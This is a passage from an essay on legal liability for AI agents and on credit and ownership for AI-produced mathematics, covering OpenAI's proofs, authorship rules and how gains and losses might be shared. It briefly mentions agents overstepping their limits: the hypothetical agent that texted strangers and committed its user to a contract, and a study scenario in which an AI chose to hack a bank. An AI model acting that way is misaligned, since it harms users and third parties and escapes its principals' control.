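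To close this gap, courts would recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. They might also extend the duty to cases where a model is clearly less safe than people can legitimately expect. Alice's storage company would benefit from the first rule, and Heyneman might benefit from the second. In the version of the Davos case where Shortwave was careful, it would use its test results to prove that it took care, and the organisers would still receive no compensation.

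Negligence liability may also do less to prevent catastrophe than Ramakrishnan suggests. In one of the article's examples, a developer worth $5 billion has a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, better safety costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and the best costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. The article says that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to choose either of the two safer options. But with basic safety, the company's expected damages are at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. It would spend an extra $40 million to avoid them if a court accepted the middle option as reasonable care. It would not spend an extra $190 million on the best option, although society would gain far more than that. The article does conclude that liability alone is not enough, and calls for outside experts or public bodies to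 check on developers before an accident. It also warns that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for dangers, since a test that finds one can become evidence against them.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), doubt that any single rule will work. They would use negligence for some applications and harms, and product liability, strict liability or special statutes for others. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product or to treat all of it as a service. They also think the available insurance should influence how much liability is reasonable.

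Sorting an agent's actions by setting is difficult because one agent can move between settings in a single night. Tasklet texted strangers and negotiated a contract, and with other permissions it might have booked a car or changed some code. Companies would keep arguing about which setting each step belonged to. Ramakrishnan similarly objects to specialised rules for models that can do almost anything.

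It might be easier to vary the rule by victim than by application. Heyneman chose to use an agent, could see at least some of its settings and agreed to Shortwave's terms, while the organisers did none of this. A court or legislature could therefore let outsiders claim against the company that supplied the agent even if everyone was careful, with insurance to cover such claims, and leave users to negligence and contract law. Shortwave would pay the organisers their 10,000 francs, and Heyneman would bear his own €4,000.

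Strict liability would need a limit. The IMDA group suggested that it might stop one or two steps from the agent, or at a fixed sum. Suppose the organisers had ordered a larger dinner because they were counting on the sponsorship, and then cancelled it, so that the caterer lost money too. A one-step limit would cover the organisers but not the caterer, who could have asked for a deposit.

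## Credit and ownership when the result is good

If Tasklet had negotiated a free speaking slot in Davos for Heyneman, he would have enjoyed it, Shortwave would have kept his subscription fee, and nobody would have asked whose idea it was, though people do ask when an agent produces something more valuable. One traditional reason for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs is that employers also profit from the work. By that reasoning, whoever would be responsible for an agent's harm should also benefit from its successes.

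In 2026 AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics, and companies, mathematicians and publishers had to decide whose names belonged on the proofs.

### A company as the author

In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof took only a straightforward query to a chatbot, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI had been testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems rather than targeting this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, but the paper containing the proof listed "OpenAI" as its only author.

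When a blog post named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked its proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Fortnow (2026), in *Authorship in the AI Age*, agrees with him in this case. He compares the paper to one on the Higgs boson that has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and lists nearly three thousand people at the end. He thinks that if OpenAI wanted to publish in a journal, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model. Patent law would not name most of these people as inventors, because they presumably did no work on unit distances. They are in the same position as Maverick, the engineer in the USPTO's example, who did no work on the model-car transaxle.

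Once a model is released, Fortnow would treat it as a tool. An outsider who used it to solve a problem, even with a single prompt, would have to disclose its role but would not have to add OpenAI as a co-author. Patent law also gives the toolmaker no credit, though it would probably not credit the person who wrote the single prompt either.

In June a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The Declaration says that credit and responsibility belong to human beings, not automated systems. When people use AI in published research, responsibility for the correctness of the arguments "remains exclusively with the human authors".

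OpenAI took a different position in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so the company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. But it attributed the arguments to its system, and said that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would be a misrepresentation.

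OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, describes its results as "produced by an internal frontier model" and names no individual researcher. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release covered 372 open problems, of which the model had fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. By 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI was calling such manuscripts a form of "raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand three new discoveries.

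*Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, quotes one of the Declaration's authors, who thought it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. This view has some merit. Taking responsibility for a theorem carries fairly little risk, because a mistake normally leads to a correction rather than a claim for damages. And OpenAI doesn't really give up the credit by assigning it to the system, since it sells the system.

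### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-documented case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's agents solved in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the agents proved that it can, in enough detail to apply the three patent tests.

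Other people posed the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. The official wording contains four statements. In two of them the flow always stays smooth, and in the other two it can break down. OpenAI's staff gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents. Because the groups were trying to prove opposite results, the staff didn't commit to a view of the answer.

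The staff then did a lot of steering. When nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from the other prize problems and showed them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, found an answer after 88 hours, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

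By OpenAI's account, no person had that vortex in mind beforehand. The staff had a research plan and managed it well, but under the AZT decision a research plan is not conception. Nor does their control of the project help them, as the dog harness case showed. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then formalised and verified the proof in 17 hours, and patent law gives no credit for checking a finished idea either. If the vortex had been a new kind of pump, it would have had no inventor. (A theorem can't be patented in any case.)

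Mathematicians have long given credit for posing problems as well as solving them. Erdős's name, for example, stays attached to his problems whoever solves them. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes subtracting from a person's credit whatever standard AI tools can reproduce and rewarding what remains, which could include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Under this proposal, OpenAI's staff would deserve some credit for taking responsibility for the proof, and perhaps for noticing that the first solution made Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They would deserve little for choosing the problem, because it was already on the most famous list in mathematics.

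Patent law has a reason to grant credit sparingly, because a patent lets its owner stop other people from using the invention. Mathematicians can thank someone who only asked a good question, since crediting a person in a paper doesn't stop anyone from using the result.

Credit can still cause bitter disputes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, were working on closely related questions about fluids. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work, and whether their private Codex material had contributed. OpenAI replied that it had started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the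 work before the pair released it. It said the proofs differ significantly and recognised the pair's priority on their own result. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

A rumour that a problem is solvable would not make anyone an inventor, however much it helped. The influence of training data is harder to deal with, because a log of the 88 hours would not record it. That missing evidence could also matter in a harm case if an agent had learned a damaging trick from an earlier user, but a court could at least ask whether the developer should have caught it.

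Scientific American also reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI offered him sole authorship of the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI says it offered a concurrent release and a joint announcement that recognised the pair's priority. If Buckmaster is right, the company was willing to name a human as the author of a proof its agents had found, weeks after calling such attribution a misrepresentation.

### "Who is that idea due to?"

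Most mathematicians who use AI don't hand over the whole problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, worked with several colleagues and two systems built on Google's Gemini to study the ways a sphere can sit inside certain geometric spaces. The mathematicians first asked the AI to prove a simple case. Its elegant proof revealed a structure they had not seen, and from this they realised how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the AI filled in the details.

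"Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?" He said he believed he would have found the proof himself given enough time, but then said he wasn't sure.

Under patent law, credit would depend on who had the complete idea first, not on whether he would have got there anyway, and each proof would be considered separately. The AI produced the proof of the simple case. The people worked out the general argument, so they conceived it if their sketch left only routine work. Yet Vakil called the first proof "the real thing", because it gave them the new idea. The cancer-drug case suggests that a human collaborator who had supplied that proof might well have been a joint inventor of the general result too. An AI can't be an inventor, so the people get its share of the credit by default.

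Credit is easier to assign in another case from the same article. Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to look for large values of a quantity that measures how complicated certain networks are. When they studied the program it had produced, they realised that the networks contained enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which they had not asked for or expected. AlphaEvolve found the networks, but the mathematicians recognised this structure in them, so they did more than Honeywell, which had only reproduced the Russian engineers' process.

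OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post by the physicist Nathaniel Craig, describes a case at the opposite extreme from Navier–Stokes. Craig worked with GPT-6 Astra, which helped turn an idea about particle physics into a detailed proof. A person who starts with a definite idea and uses AI to work it out has a strong claim to the result, as Burroughs Wellcome did when the NIH tested its drug.

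### Authors must be able to answer for the work

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an organisation that advises journals. COPE, which Fortnow quotes, says AI tools can't be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". They also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer science journals, requires each author to be an identifiable human, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for everything in the work. *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of its ten advances with the ACM.

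But it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI qualifies. Staff who worked on the manuscripts could meet the third condition by agreeing to answer for them. If the system generated the arguments, though, they would struggle to meet the second, unless preparing and revising a text counts as a substantial intellectual contribution. The ACM's rule therefore makes taking responsibility necessary for credit but not sufficient. A proof can have people who answer for it and still have no eligible author, much as an invention can have no inventor even though someone owns the machine that produced it.

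In the comments under the Silicon Reckoner post, one reader suggests that the ACM should let people list an AI as a co-author. The human authors must already answer for all the content, so the AI would not need to take responsibility. Another reader thinks that credit for a publication's good points should go to whoever takes the blame for its bad ones. On that view, an AI company that wants credit for what its software produces should accept liability for the harm the software does.

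The first proposal would at least tell readers where the argument came from. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi offers a way to do this without making the AI an author. He sorts AI's role into four levels, from tool to autonomous discoverer. Even at the top level, people would be the authors, but the paper would need a section on what the AI contributed, and named individuals would answer for specific parts of the work. He worries that banning AI authorship without such a section encourages researchers to hide the AI's part and take full credit. He cites a survey of 416 researchers in which 37% had used AI in manuscripts but only 14% had disclosed it. A contributor section seems better than co-authorship because it gives readers the same information and makes clear who is responsible for errors.

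Responsibility is harder to define when nobody understands the argument. By long-standing custom, an author should understand a proof, check it personally and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from an independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted, observes that someone can now prompt an AI to produce a proof without being able to do any of these things. Caparelli Piochi would hold authors responsible for how they validated the result rather than for the AI's reasoning. This works quite well for a proof in Lean, where the computer checks the steps and the authors are responsible for whether the statement it checked is the one they meant to prove.

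One of the ten advances was in quantum computing. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he found what he considers its crux, a way of aligning quantum states, deep in the paper and introduced as if it were obvious. The Lean proof did not help him understand it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a broader complaint about the October release of 722 manuscripts. They argue that a theorem joins shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that people have limited attention.

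Someone has to read machine proofs, which will be slow work on results that belong to other people or to no one. Patent law gives nothing to a person who only explains an existing idea, and mathematicians would be unwise to copy that rule. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts, and crediting people who take part in large collaborations. If credit exists partly to encourage useful work, much of it should now go to the people who make machine proofs intelligible, since machines will produce the proofs with or without it.

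### Less credit, the same blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that ordinary users can deserve blame for bad AI output more easily than credit for good output. People earn credit mainly through effort and skill, and typing a short prompt takes little of either, but they can deserve blame simply for failing to take care. Someone who publishes a fine AI-written essay therefore deserves less praise than if they had written it themselves, but using AI doesn't similarly reduce their blame for publishing a harmful falsehood it made up.

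*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp et al., 2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge users who had produced something beneficial or harmful. The users had worked without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model personalised by training on their own earlier writing. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good result from the personalised model than from the standard one, presumably because the personalised model drew more on the user's own work. For harmful results, the type of model made no significant difference to the blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed users more when they had used either type of model than when they had used none.

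These findings fit the argument fairly well, since a person's own earlier work earned them credit without adding to their blame. They seem to differ from Carro and Lagnado's results, in which the user's blame fell sharply when the AI chose to hack the bank. This is probably because a user who puts out a text has had a chance to read it, whereas the user in the bank story had let the AI choose the means. The asymmetry may therefore be weaker for agents than for chatbots, because a user who gives up control of the means loses some of the blame along with the credit.

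### Who gets the money

Credit is easier to share than money. As Stephen Thaler found with his AI system DABUS, nobody can patent an invention that no human conceived. This benefits the public once the invention is disclosed, but it gives a company that owns an inventive agent a reason to keep the results secret or exaggerate an employee's part in them.

The contract usually determines whether the user or the developer owns an output. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use assign to the user any rights the company has in the output, and Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar clause. These clauses can't create a right that the law withholds. If a user's agent designs a pump on its own, she owns the drawing as far as OpenAI is concerned, but she can't patent the pump. Another customer might also receive a very similar design.

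Developers may not always be so generous. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, predicted that licensing, intellectual property agreements and pricing based on results would share in the value created as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery. A company can also keep the whole result by being its own user. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, Axios reports, using a model that nobody outside the company could buy. It doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize, but a company that found a new battery this way would have little reason not to profit from it. Its customers might then have to compete with their supplier, which also knows roughly what they have been working on.

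### Should gains and losses go together?

There are good reasons to divide rewards and damages differently. A reward for an invention is meant to encourage people to find useful things and tell others about them, so it makes sense to give the reward to whoever did that. Damages are meant to compensate a victim and encourage precautions. A company that trained a hospital's research model could therefore reasonably get no share in a drug the hospital finds with it, but owe a large share of the damages if the model's agent wipes patient records.

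The best reply concerns risk. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let an agent run unsupervised experiments in a customer's laboratory. The experiments have a 20% chance of producing a discovery worth $1 million and a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $6 million. The expected gain is $200,000 and the expected loss is $300,000, so the developer should not let the agent run them.

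| Developer's share of gains | Developer's share of losses | Developer's expected result | Does it run the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | +$60,000 | Yes |
| 30% | 30% | –$30,000 | No |
| 0% | 100% | –$300,000 | No |

With 30% of the gains and none of the losses, the developer runs the agent anyway. With 30% of both, it makes the right decision, as it would with any other equal shares, because the gains and losses shrink in proportion. In the last row, the developer bears all the losses and gets none of the gains, and it makes the right decision only by luck. It would also refuse if the discovery were worth $2 million, when the expected gain would be $400,000 and the agent should run. Ramakrishnan worries about this excessive caution.

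Matching each party's share of the losses to its share of the gains is a sensible starting point for deciding whether to run an agent, but a poor guide to how carefully to run it. Suppose a $60,000 safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $100,000. The safeguard is worth buying, but a developer that bears 30% of the losses would save only $30,000, so it leaves the safeguard out. To get the safeguard installed, the law has to make a careless developer bear more of the loss, whatever share of the discovery it receives.

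Shortwave's gains and losses can balance across its business even if they don't balance in each incident. It would have earned nothing extra from a free slot in Davos, but it collects subscriptions from everyone whose agent works properly, and it can charge enough to cover losses from the agents that don't. Heyneman would have kept a lucky result, so it is fair that he should bear some ordinary bad luck, such as a slot at eight in the morning in an empty room. But the lack of a check on promises was not ordinary bad luck, and his claim to the slot is no reason to make him bear the loss from the missing check.

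It would be worrying if a developer took a percentage of its customers' discoveries and kept the old cap on its liability. At present OpenAI's standard terms give customers the outputs and limit damages, so the company has only a small stake in any one result, good or bad. If it took 10% of the revenue from a drug but could never owe more than a year's fees, it would gain from every risky experiment that succeeded and lose almost nothing on the others. A drug company has the lawyers to refuse such a contract, or to insist that the developer also cover at least 10% of the losses. Someone on a $50 monthly plan has to accept the terms, so a court or legislature would have to remove the cap for those customers.
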